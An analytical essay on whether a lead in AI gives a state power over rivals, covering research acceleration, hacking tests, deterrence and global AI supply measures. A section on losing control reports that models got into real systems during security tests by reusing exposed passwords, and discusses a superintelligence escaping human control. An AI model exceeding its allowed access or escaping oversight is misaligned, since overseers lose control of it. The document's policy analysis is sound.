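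Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

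Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up, which suggests that the company thinks it knows something worth copying.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that in many tests over the past year, AI agents working on their own could make progress on research tasks whose results are easy to check. It also describes a harder test, in which agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors judged the results and rejected both.

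These findings are compatible with METR's. Much of the work in an AI laboratory is writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and AI that does this well can double a team's speed while people still supply most of the good ideas. The two rejections therefore don't show that AI is not accelerating research, nor does METR's estimate show that laboratories no longer need researchers.

A doubling of research speed would become an intelligence explosion only if the speed kept rising. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But laboratories may run out of tasks that AI can easily take over, and then its weakness at open-ended research would matter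 more.

Even a compounding acceleration would widen the gap between countries only if the follower did not share in it. Chinese researchers can also use AI, including American AI, to write their code. Replacing the fourfold speed-up in Sytsma's formula with METR's doubling gives a λx of about 0.18, enough for a lead to reinforce itself. But the formula assumes that only the leader has automated its research and that a quarter of its extra progress remains uncopied. It also covers only software progress, whereas METR measured overall progress.

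If American progress has sped up, each month of lag now represents more progress than it used to. At 1.9 times the old pace, Raschka's figure of three months represents nearly six months of progress at the old pace. So although the Chinese lag has more than halved from Epoch's average of seven months, the gap in capability may have shrunk by only about a fifth. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, it would have shrunk by about two-fifths.

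The technology gap has narrowed a little on either estimate, which would be surprising if λx had been strongly positive. But the acceleration that METR measured began only in late 2025, and the November rule on foreign data centres is a few weeks old. If the lag lengthened during 2027 while American progress stayed this fast, that would be the first good evidence that the lead had begun to grow.

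## Can a lead be turned into power over other states?

Suppose Avaria's lead grows until its best AI is two years ahead of anything in Belmar. The lead alone gives Avaria no say over Belmar's laws, trade or foreign policy. To gain that influence, Avaria has to use its AI to do something that Belmar fears or wants, before anyone else can. Premise 2 of the dominance doctrine is that a large gap in capability yields this kind of superiority.

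*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists and examines what the United States or China would gain from it. It concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would still have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks, and do so cost-effectively compared with other methods. A government with a system that could design a perfect tank might still find it cheaper to buy a thousand ordinary ones. CNAS calls its method "informed speculation", which is a fair description because there is no data on countries with AGI.

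### Five mechanisms

CNAS names five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political after-effects. Each requires a good deal to happen outside the laboratory.

An AI that designs a better battery adds nothing to economic growth until somebody builds a factory to make it, which takes land, permits, lithium and electricity. In RAND's model, whether the economic gap between countries then widens depends on feedback. A country also has to turn growth into power over other states. The United States had the world's largest economy by 1900 but kept only a small peacetime army until the Second World War.

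To influence what people abroad read and believe, a state needs apps, platforms or news outlets that foreigners already use, and some authority over the companies that run them. China blocks most of the large American platforms, so few people there would see an essay written in Mandarin by an American AI, however persuasive it was.

Military capability requires both equipment and armed forces that know how to use it. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI would give a state strategic surprise only if the state integrated its applications into its military capabilities. In May 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, and many of them had thicker armour. But Germany had put radios in its tanks, grouped them into divisions and planned its campaign around them. An army with excellent AI but outdated organisation might be defeated as France was.

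Losing control of its AI mostly reduces a state's power. To prevent this, the state must build ways to monitor and stop its AI that work even if the AI is cleverer than the people overseeing it.

The political effects of a lead could strengthen or weaken the leading state. If AGI puts millions of people out of work, a government may have to spend much of what it gains on preventing unrest at home. CNAS wants the US government to prepare programmes to reduce the effects on society, which would mean changing taxes, benefits and training. Foreign governments will also react, and some may form alliances against the leader.

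A lead in AI gives a state power over a rival only if the state can put it to use before the rival catches up. Most of the changes this requires take years, and no state could reorganise an army in the roughly three months by which American models led in December.

### Hacking, the quickest conversion

Hacking requires few of these steps. A model that can break into a network needs a connection to it and some chips to run on, but nobody has to build a factory first.

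The best recent evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models on simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in, so a model has to find weaknesses the designers didn't intend. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

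The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute said earlier in the year that its test networks also lacked defensive tools and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. So the result does not show how the models would do against a network defended by a competent team.

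The AI Security Institute had also switched off the safeguards that stop the models from helping with attacks (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so members of the public should not expect the same results. But a government with authority over the developer could switch off the safeguards too, so this condition matters much less for what a state could do.

Real attacks have been more ordinary so far. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more of these attacks since September. The agency said the attackers used no new weaknesses, and it partly blamed cheap, capable open models. The attackers did not need the best AI, which is a problem for anyone hoping to turn hacking into a national advantage.

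Attackers may still have the advantage for a while. Dave Chismon, an official at the agency, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker can let an AI try anything, but a hospital that lets an AI disconnect suspicious machines risks disconnecting its intensive care unit.

Even a successful cyberattack does not give the attacker control over the other state. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. Engineers restored it by hand, and Ukraine did not change its policy towards Russia. Threatening to hack a state is also harder than threatening to bomb it. Avaria has to convince Belmar that it can get into Belmar's systems, and any proof it gives may help Belmar find and close the hole, whereas a missile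 is just as useful after the enemy has seen it. Avaria could solve this problem with an AI that found new holes faster than Belmar could close old ones, but Belmar would also have an AI looking for holes.

An attack on an enemy's radar and communications could matter much more if an invasion followed, but Avaria would need an army for that. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring military advantages, but thinks the old limits on turning military capability into political results would remain. The Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's favourite example, illustrates those limits. The coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, yet Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

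### If capability rises in small steps

According to the doctrine, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage over every rival. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether AGI would give anyone such an advantage. They also point out that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. If no level of AI brings domination, a country that is behind can still catch up or join with others to resist the leader.

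One reason a lead might not give a state power over others is that AI may improve in small steps. Suppose Avaria's model gets a little better every month, and Corvia reaches each level three months later. There may never be a month when Avaria can do something terrible that Corvia can't counter. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that policymakers and experts at a meeting it held saw the risks of AI emerging as systems grew more capable, without depending on a single milestone. CNAS also allows that AGI might arrive without anyone being able to identify the day it did.

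But small steps in capability can have sudden effects. Suppose Belmar has ten nuclear submarines, and Avaria must find all ten before it dares to attack. If Avaria has a 50 percent chance of finding each one, and finding one does not help it find the next, its chance of finding all ten is about 0.1 percent. If its chance of finding each one rises to 90 percent, its chance of finding all ten rises to about 35 percent, and at 99 percent it reaches about 90 percent. Gradual improvements in Avaria's sensors can therefore take Belmar from safe to nearly defenceless.

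The British test shows a similar jump, from a model that never got through Zero Energy to later models that always did. The scoring may explain part of this jump, because it gives no credit for getting most of the way.

So gradual progress does not rule out a decisive advantage, but the leader has to get through the whole dangerous stretch before the follower enters it or finds a defence. If Avaria needs three years to get from 50 percent to 99 percent, a three-month lead helps little, and Belmar has time to build more submarines. If an intelligence explosion cuts the three years to two months, Avaria could reach 99 percent before Corvia reaches 50. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who expects AI to improve steadily, but weak against Aschenbrenner, who expects an intelligence explosion.

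### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably let its owner find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons and shoot down any that remained. He also expected new weapons a thousand times as destructive as today's, so that deterrence would break down repeatedly. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them, as reported in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

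Belmar could take obvious countermeasures, such as building decoys, moving its missile launchers more often, or building more missiles. Avaria would have the harder job, because it would have to succeed against nearly all of Belmar's weapons on the first try, without a rehearsal. Its president would have to risk several cities on an AI's estimate that the plan would work. Even if that estimate were 95 percent, only a few presidents would take the risk.

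*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) contains conflicting views on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. If it mainly spread those capabilities, even the winner of the race might end up less safe.

Fearon seems more likely to be right as long as leads last only months. His argument is weaker if a leader gets many years ahead in research, because the countermeasures would have to work against weapons nobody in Belmar has imagined.

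Even if deterrence holds, it protects Belmar only from the worst attacks. A government would not start a nuclear war because foreign hackers had stolen its trade secrets or a foreign company had taken its best customers. A state leading in AI could gain a good deal in these ways without challenging its rival's nuclear deterrent.

Deterrence might also survive in a more dangerous form. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. A weaker state that was losing ground might let a machine decide when to launch, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about who was ahead. A secret cyberattack could make this worse, because Belmar might go into a confrontation unaware that Avaria had disabled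 its missiles.

### Striking before the lead becomes permanent

A country that expects a rival to gain a permanent advantage next year has a reason to act against it this year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the main risks of a race. They think such a war is most plausible when the leader will not, or cannot, credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Such a promise would be hard to believe, because if Avaria were the leader, it could sign a treaty with Belmar today and break it in five years, when Belmar could no longer do anything about it.

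The more convinced rival states are that the first country to build AGI will rule the world, the more reason they have to bomb its data centres before it succeeds. CNAS, an American think tank, recommends that the US government rehearse when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Chinese planners can presumably hold similar exercises about the United States.

A rival might be able to slow the leader through sabotage without starting a war. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and no war followed. A rival could try to damage a data centre's cooling system in the same way, or bribe somebody who works there. Even if each act of sabotage set the leader back by only a few months, repeated sabotage might stop a short lead from growing.

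Such attacks may be less likely than the argument suggests. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Bombing American or Chinese data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. The attacker would also need to know when to strike, and a model about to become dangerous looks the same from outside as one that isn't. That uncertainty might persuade a cautious government to wait, though it might also lead a frightened one to strike early.

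### Losing control of the winning system

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race. As in past arms races, a rival may overtake you or the race may start a war. The new danger is losing control of a superintelligence. They write that a state that won with superintelligence could put itself at the top of the international order, but if the superintelligence escaped human control, it might take that place itself.

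Racing makes this more likely if it leads developers to cut corners on safety. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to Martin's September article. These were small warnings, because the models were not trying to take over anything, but they did go outside the tests their developers had meant them to stay in.

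People who favour racing have two main replies. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a long lead has time to pause and check that it can trust its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the other reply, that research on controlling AI depends on having advanced AI, both to study and to help do the research, so a country that slows down would also slow its safety research.

The second reply is partly convincing, because researchers cannot easily test a method of controlling superhuman systems on systems that are not superhuman. This shows that safety research needs strong models, but not that it needs them a month before China has them. Aschenbrenner's reply requires the leader to give up part of its lead voluntarily. A government that believes the future depends on that lead will find this very hard, especially if it doesn't know how long the lead is.

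A leader also cannot draw much power from its AI without trusting it. If Avaria keeps its system in a guarded room and has people check every answer, the risk is fairly low, but the work is slow. To run factories, fight wars and break into networks faster than any human can, Avaria has to let the AI act without waiting for permission. The steps that turn capability into power are largely the ones that make a loss of control dangerous. Avaria also has to get this right more than once, since such risks continue long after the first AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out.

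### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has once before had sole possession of a revolutionary weapon. Its lead was unmistakable for four years, from its test of the first atomic bomb in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949.

The United States gained some advantages from building the atomic bomb first. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped to end the war with Japan, though historians dispute how much it mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war. Afterwards, the bomb let the United States send most of its soldiers home while still promising to protect Western Europe. It may also have made Stalin more careful. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948 but did not shoot down the planes that supplied the city.

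The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe, or prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 or the communist victory in China in 1949. Aschenbrenner's plan is for the United States to get well ahead in AI and then offer China generous terms. The closest precedent for such an offer is from 1946, when the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its own bombs, and the Soviet Union refused.

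The monopoly achieved so little partly because the United States was slow to turn it into military power. It had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about fifty in the middle of 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. By the time it had hundreds, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, a close copy of an American one that spies had helped it build. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The United States had overestimated its lead and failed to protect it from theft, and both mistakes would be easy to repeat with AI.

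The other reason the United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into domination was restraint. Some Americans called for a preventive war while the Soviet Union had no bomb, but President Truman rejected the idea. The history therefore does not show that no government could have used such a monopoly to dominate.

A lead in AI may be easier to turn into power over other states than America's lead in atomic weapons was. An atomic bomb could not help anyone design a better one, so the American lead did not reinforce itself. Bombs required scarce uranium or plutonium, whereas a state can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it has. A bomb was also too destructive to use in most disputes, while AI can routinely spy, steal or disrupt on a small scale. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, thinks superintelligence might provide a "wonder weapon" that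 could disable an enemy's command systems, which the early atomic bombs could not do.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that favour the follower. American aircraft detected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test within days, but nothing similar would reveal a new AI system, so a leader could lose its monopoly without noticing. The American nuclear monopoly also lasted four years, far longer than any AI lead over China that analysts have recently measured.

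### When racing pays

Whether a government should race depends on how much better it is to come first than second, and therefore on how well a lead can be turned into power. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, presents a simple model of this decision. In the model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them builds AGI first.

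The model has four numbers:

- **A** is what the first country to build AGI gains.
- **B** is what the other country gains, by using AGI after somebody else has built it.
- **x** is the chance that a country at the normal pace still comes first if the other accelerates. It is less than one half.
- **c** is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, because of accidents, misuse or war.

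A country gains by accelerating alone if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by what coming first is worth. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter, the left side is 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table shows what Avaria and Corvia can expect with these numbers, and how that changes if c or B is higher.

| | Both keep the normal pace | Only Avaria accelerates | Both accelerate |
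|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10, B = 20 | 60 each | Avaria 70, Corvia 30 | 50 each |
| c = 30, B = 20 | 60 each | Avaria 50, Corvia 10 | 30 each |
| c = 10, B = 70 | 85 each | Avaria 82.5, Corvia 67.5 | 75 each |

In the first row, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which sensible choices by each side lead to a result neither wants. In the second row, the danger is greater and neither country wants to accelerate alone. But if Avaria thinks Corvia will accelerate, it should accelerate too, since 30 is better than 10. The two countries can avoid the race only if each trusts the other not to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise verification, which lets each country check what the other is doing. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials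 to set up a channel for further talks, a first step that falls far short of inspections.

In another version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI seems far off. With the numbers in the first row, suppose a country also earns 2 more per round when both go slowly than it would by accelerating alone. Then neither country gains by accelerating if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 17 percent. However, the assumption that going slowly earns more in the meantime is doubtful, because the companies with the best models tend to attract customers.

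The model also assumes that both countries see the risks the same way and that second place is always worth something. A government that expects the winner to conquer it would give second place (B) a large negative value, and almost no accident risk would then be high enough to make racing a mistake for it. If CNAS is right that AGI converts into power slowly and uncertainly, the value of winning (A) is closer to B, and there is much less reason to race.

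A country can also raise B by itself. Nuclear planners speak of riding out an attack, which means having forces that can survive a first strike, so that nobody feels pressed to shoot first. A rideout strategy for AI would prepare a country to live through a rival's lead until it could catch up. Belmar might hide its missiles better, keep its power stations able to run by hand, and buy defensive AI that is only a few months old. CNAS suggests that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

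In the table's third row, second place is worth 70 instead of 20, and a country no longer gains by accelerating alone, even though accidents do no more damage than before. A country that expects to survive coming second also has less reason to bomb the leader's data centres. But enduring a rival's lead works only if the lead eventually shrinks or levels off. This strategy also offers little protection if the leader loses control of its AI, because there would then be nobody for Belmar's hidden missiles to deter.

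## Who supplies the world's AI now

American companies design most of the AI chips the world buys, and Chinese companies publish the open-weight models that developers most often build on. Officials in Washington and Beijing can therefore each cite figures to support the claim that their country supplies the world's AI. David Sacks's 80 percent figure could be true of chips but far from true of models.

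### Chips, cloud and data centres

America's lead is widest in chips. By the estimate that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even if China's other chipmakers together produced as much as Huawei, American designs would provide more than 90 percent of the total. The United States has therefore probably passed Sacks's 80 percent in chips already. The estimate covers what companies produce, not what they sell abroad. It also counts a chip as American if an American company designed it, although Taiwan makes most of the best chips.

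Popular Chinese models do not necessarily weaken this lead, because developers who download them still need chips to run them. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing AI models, reports that most models on the site work best on Nvidia's chips. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* likewise describes Chinese models leading in downloads while Nvidia dominates the hardware. That could change, since Chinese developers have begun to release models that explicitly support Chinese chips. If China could make enough of those chips to export, its models might help sell them.

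The United States also leads in cloud computing, though the usual market share figures cover much more than AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received more than 60 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, compared with about 4 percent for Alibaba.

Epoch AI found in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it knew of was in the United States, and about 15 percent was in China. These figures measure where the machines are, not who supplies them, so a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia would count as Malaysian.

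### Closed models and the apps people use

Most top American models are closed (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*), so download counts leave them out. User numbers and revenue are better guides to how widely people use them.

South Korean developers are fond of Chinese models, but the country's public mostly uses American ones. In April, 23.45 million people there used ChatGPT, 8.45 million used Google's Gemini and 2.41 million used Claude, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Wave of Global Entrants... 82% Reliance on Foreign AI*. Those were the three most popular AI apps, and ChatGPT alone reached nearly half the population. The figures include free users, and someone who used all three apps counts three times.

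American developers are also far ahead in revenue. OpenAI said its annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Cynthia Zhang, a venture capitalist in Hong Kong, thinks Chinese developers are unlikely to match OpenAI or Anthropic soon, though their sales are growing rapidly, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026). Zhang expects open models to take revenue from closed ones, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate the American lead.

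Applications are harder to assign to a country. Zhang says Harvey, an American company that makes AI tools for lawyers, is developing its own model from Chinese open-source technology. A London law firm that pays Harvey might then be buying an American application built on a Chinese model.

### Downloads of open-weight models

Chinese developers lead in downloads of open-weight models, but the size of their lead depends on which downloads are counted. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5 percent. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a wider gap for popular new models, using data from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found an even wider gap among about 1,500 leading language models, with 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and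 723 million of American ones.

| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Downloads from its site, year to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| The Decoder | Downloads of popular new models, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

A commentary from Herald Corp, a South Korean publisher, puts the Chinese share at only 17.1 percent, still more than the American share. One likely reason the estimates differ is that about half of all downloads in the site's history are of models with no clear country, such as those that volunteers publish. Leaving these out makes every country's share larger.

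Chinese companies and officials give much bigger totals. Alibaba said in August that its Qwen models had received more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The article compares this with Hugging Face's 2026 counts of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But Lambert and Brand counted about 154 million Qwen downloads in February, a pace that would give less than a billion in six months. Alibaba may have counted downloads from other websites and included more kinds of model. China's industry ministry claims that Chinese open-source models had received more than 10 billion downloads by July, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) in the state-owned Global Times.

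Even an accurate count of downloads is a poor measure of how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download. A program that automatically tests software may request the same small model thousands of times, while a bank that copies a large model onto its own machines and uses it for years may add only one download.

Small models therefore dominate the totals. Those with fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) account for 83 percent of all downloads in the site's history, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report Hugging Face published in August. One small model for comparing sentences, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, more than Lambert and Brand counted for all the leading Chinese language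 models in over two years. A model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December, adds little to such totals.

Alibaba accounts for most of China's lead in downloads. In February, six of its small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Lambert and Brand compared models with others of similar size and found that two large American models, from OpenAI and Nvidia, had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while recent large models from DeepSeek and Z.ai had fewer than expected.

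### What developers build on

A derivative is an altered version of another model, such as Qwen trained further on Korean contracts. The number of derivatives shows which models developers chose to work with, and automatic requests do not inflate it. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Developers were adding about 200 Qwen derivatives a day.

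Many derivatives involve little new work. The AI Wire mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into a single file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. About 86 percent of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, so most derivatives probably have few users. But serious developers also build on Chinese models. Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in 2026 started from Chinese ones.

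The best national study comes from South Korea. Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, examined 1,845 derivatives that Korean-linked accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*, reports the results:

| Origin of the underlying model | Share of derivatives, January to August 2026 |
|---|---|
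| China | 49.3% |
| United States | 35.9% |
| South Korea | 14.9% |

In 2023 the Chinese share was 1.2 percent and the American share was 79.5 percent. Korean developers therefore changed their habits in about three years, and could presumably change them again.

Nearly all of the Chinese share comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for 864 of the derivatives. All other Chinese models together account for fewer than fifty. If Alibaba stopped publishing new Qwen models, China's position in South Korea would depend on whether developers there switched to another Chinese company's models or to Google's.

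Lee (2026) reported the same study under the headline *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, but Choi counted published models, not services. An industry official told Lee that Qwen's rise reflects "lightweight experiments and day-to-day development work". Some services do use Chinese models. An official at a Korean AI company told Moon that the company mainly uses Qwen and DeepSeek for services with many users, because their running costs matter more.

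Qwen components were used even in a project meant to make South Korea less dependent on foreign models. The government has put about 200 billion won ($151 million) into a competition to develop Korean models, and it eliminated one contestant, Naver Cloud, for using the Qwen components.

### Tokens and money

Token counts come closer to measuring how much work models do. The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Among the most-used open models there, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. By 11 October, Chinese models had led American ones in weekly use on OpenRouter for 24 weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global.

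OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare prices and switch models. Tunguz (2026), an American investor, finds its figures useful but warns that OpenRouter is "not the whole AI economy". Its figures do not include a bank that buys directly from Anthropic or runs Qwen on its own machines.

Token counts can also exaggerate how much work a model does. The Korean study found that Chinese models cost about one thirty-fourth as much per output token as comparable top models, but only about a quarter as much over a full set of test tasks. If output made up most of the bill, the Chinese models generated roughly eight times as many tokens to do the same job, and a token count would show eight times as much use.

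The money from those tokens may also go to a company outside the country where the model was developed. Fireworks, for example, is a hosting company in California. Zhang says it runs Chinese open-source models for large companies and earns more than $1 billion a year.

### How one month can produce two winners

Suppose Avaria sells a closed model and Corvia gives away a family of open-weight ones. In one month:

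- Twenty million people pay $10 each for Avaria's model and use a million tokens each.
- A university's test program downloads a small Corvian model every minute, or 43,200 times.
- Five hundred students each download a Corvian model, alter it and publish the result.
- An insurer pays a hosting company in Avaria to run a large Corvian model on forty years of old claims. This takes 30 trillion tokens, at 50 cents per million.
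- Belmar's tax office downloads the large model once, and 3,000 clerks use it on the office's own machines.

| Measure | Avaria | Corvia |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 0 | About 43,700 |
| Derivatives | 0 | 500 |
| Tokens that outsiders can count | 20 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Users | 20 million | About 3,500 |
| Revenue of the model's developer | $200 million | $0 |

Corvia leads on the first three measures, and Avaria leads on users and revenue. Avaria's hosting company also collects $15 million from the insurer for running Corvia's model. The tax office probably relies on Corvia more than anyone else in the example does, but it adds only one download to Corvia's total, and nobody outside the office sees its tokens.

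### Why African developers choose open-weight models

For many African developers, the first reason is price. Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, used a Chinese model to build JibuDocs, which turns paper legal records into searchable databases. He adapted the model with about a million legal files and spent roughly $25,000. He estimated that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million, according to *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. His estimated fortyfold saving is much larger than the fourfold one in the Korean tests, but it comes from comparing an open-weight model with a closed one, so an American open-weight model might have saved him nearly as much.

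Munga similarly argues that African developers in general choose Chinese AI for what it offers, not because it is Chinese, and that they might choose differently if American companies offered something competitive.

Language is another reason. Africa has more than 2,000 living languages, but in October 2025 ChatGPT officially supported only 59 languages from the whole world. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI tried to improve language support for Uganda. Sunbird started with Qwen 3 and trained it further on text in Ugandan languages, much of it not online. To collect this text, it scanned out-of-print books, transcribed radio programmes and matched up Bible translations verse by verse. The larger of the two resulting models translated 24 of 31 Ugandan languages more accurately than the alternatives tested. When asked in Acholi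 how to apply for a passport, the smaller model explained the steps, while ChatGPT mistook the request for a question about kilometres.

Sunflower now gives farmers weather forecasts and advice on crops, according to *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report republished by allAfrica. Sunflower's developers also tried models from Meta and Google, but Qwen understood Ugandan languages better.

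Sunflower counts toward the Chinese total because it is built on Qwen, but much of what makes it valuable is Ugandan. Sunbird collected the text and tested the results with people who speak the languages. It could also use that text to train another model, and for newer work it chose Google's Gemma, an American model, partly to save computing power. Munga adds that Gemma's small models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, and that Sunbird could train them for speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read. allAfrica gives another reason, that Sunflower had given pro-Beijing answers about China's political system.

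Developers also like being able to keep sensitive data on their own machines. In November, the African company Amini released a small open-weight model that turns paper records into data and runs on a single chip inside a government's own data centre. Amini (2026) reports that the model reads about 15,000 pages an hour, at a computing cost of 22 cents per thousand pages.

Running a model locally still takes chips, servers and technical skill, so a developer may end up relying less on the model's maker and more on suppliers of hardware and cloud services. This can help American chip companies, but it can also help China, since Huawei already has many data centres and cloud services in Africa, and China sometimes offers developers free computing power.

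African companies also use both Chinese and Western models. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform, uses GLM, from the Chinese company Z.AI, for routine work such as sorting data and answering some customers, and Western models for harder or more sensitive jobs. If the routine work uses more tokens but the harder jobs cost more, Curacel runs more tokens through the Chinese model while spending more on Western ones.

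Other African developers want to own more of the AI they use. Njaaga reports in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* that Kenyan researchers have urged African governments to build their own systems on Chinese open models instead of simply importing foreign technology. Vambo AI went further and trained its MORENA model from scratch on 12 African languages. MORENA beat larger models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on a language test, according to *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* (Udinmwen, 2026). A small specialised model like this can take a market from both American and Chinese suppliers, though it probably still runs on imported chips.

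### Which leads bring an advantage

| Layer or measure | Who leads | What the supplier gains |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | United States, by far | Income, and control of something hard to replace |
| Cloud services | United States, though Huawei is strong in Africa | Regular income and continuing control |
| Closed models, by users and revenue | United States, by far | Income, and often knowledge of how people use the models |
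| Open-weight models, by downloads | China | Little directly |
| Open-weight models, by derivatives | China | Developers who know its technology |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | China | Income only if the developer also runs the model |
| Applications | United States in popular chatbots; otherwise unclear | Income and direct contact with users |

America's leads are worth more at present because they bring in money that companies can spend on chips and research, and because they involve things a supplier can withhold. China's leads are mostly in products that Chinese companies have already given away. Downloads, such as Qwen's, are the weakest measure of national advantage, so they don't prove that China is winning.

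Derivatives deserve more attention than downloads because they show which models developers are learning to use, and those developers may later choose the technology for a bank or a ministry. But South Korea's rapid move to Qwen and Sunbird's use of Gemma suggest that developers will switch when another model suits them better.

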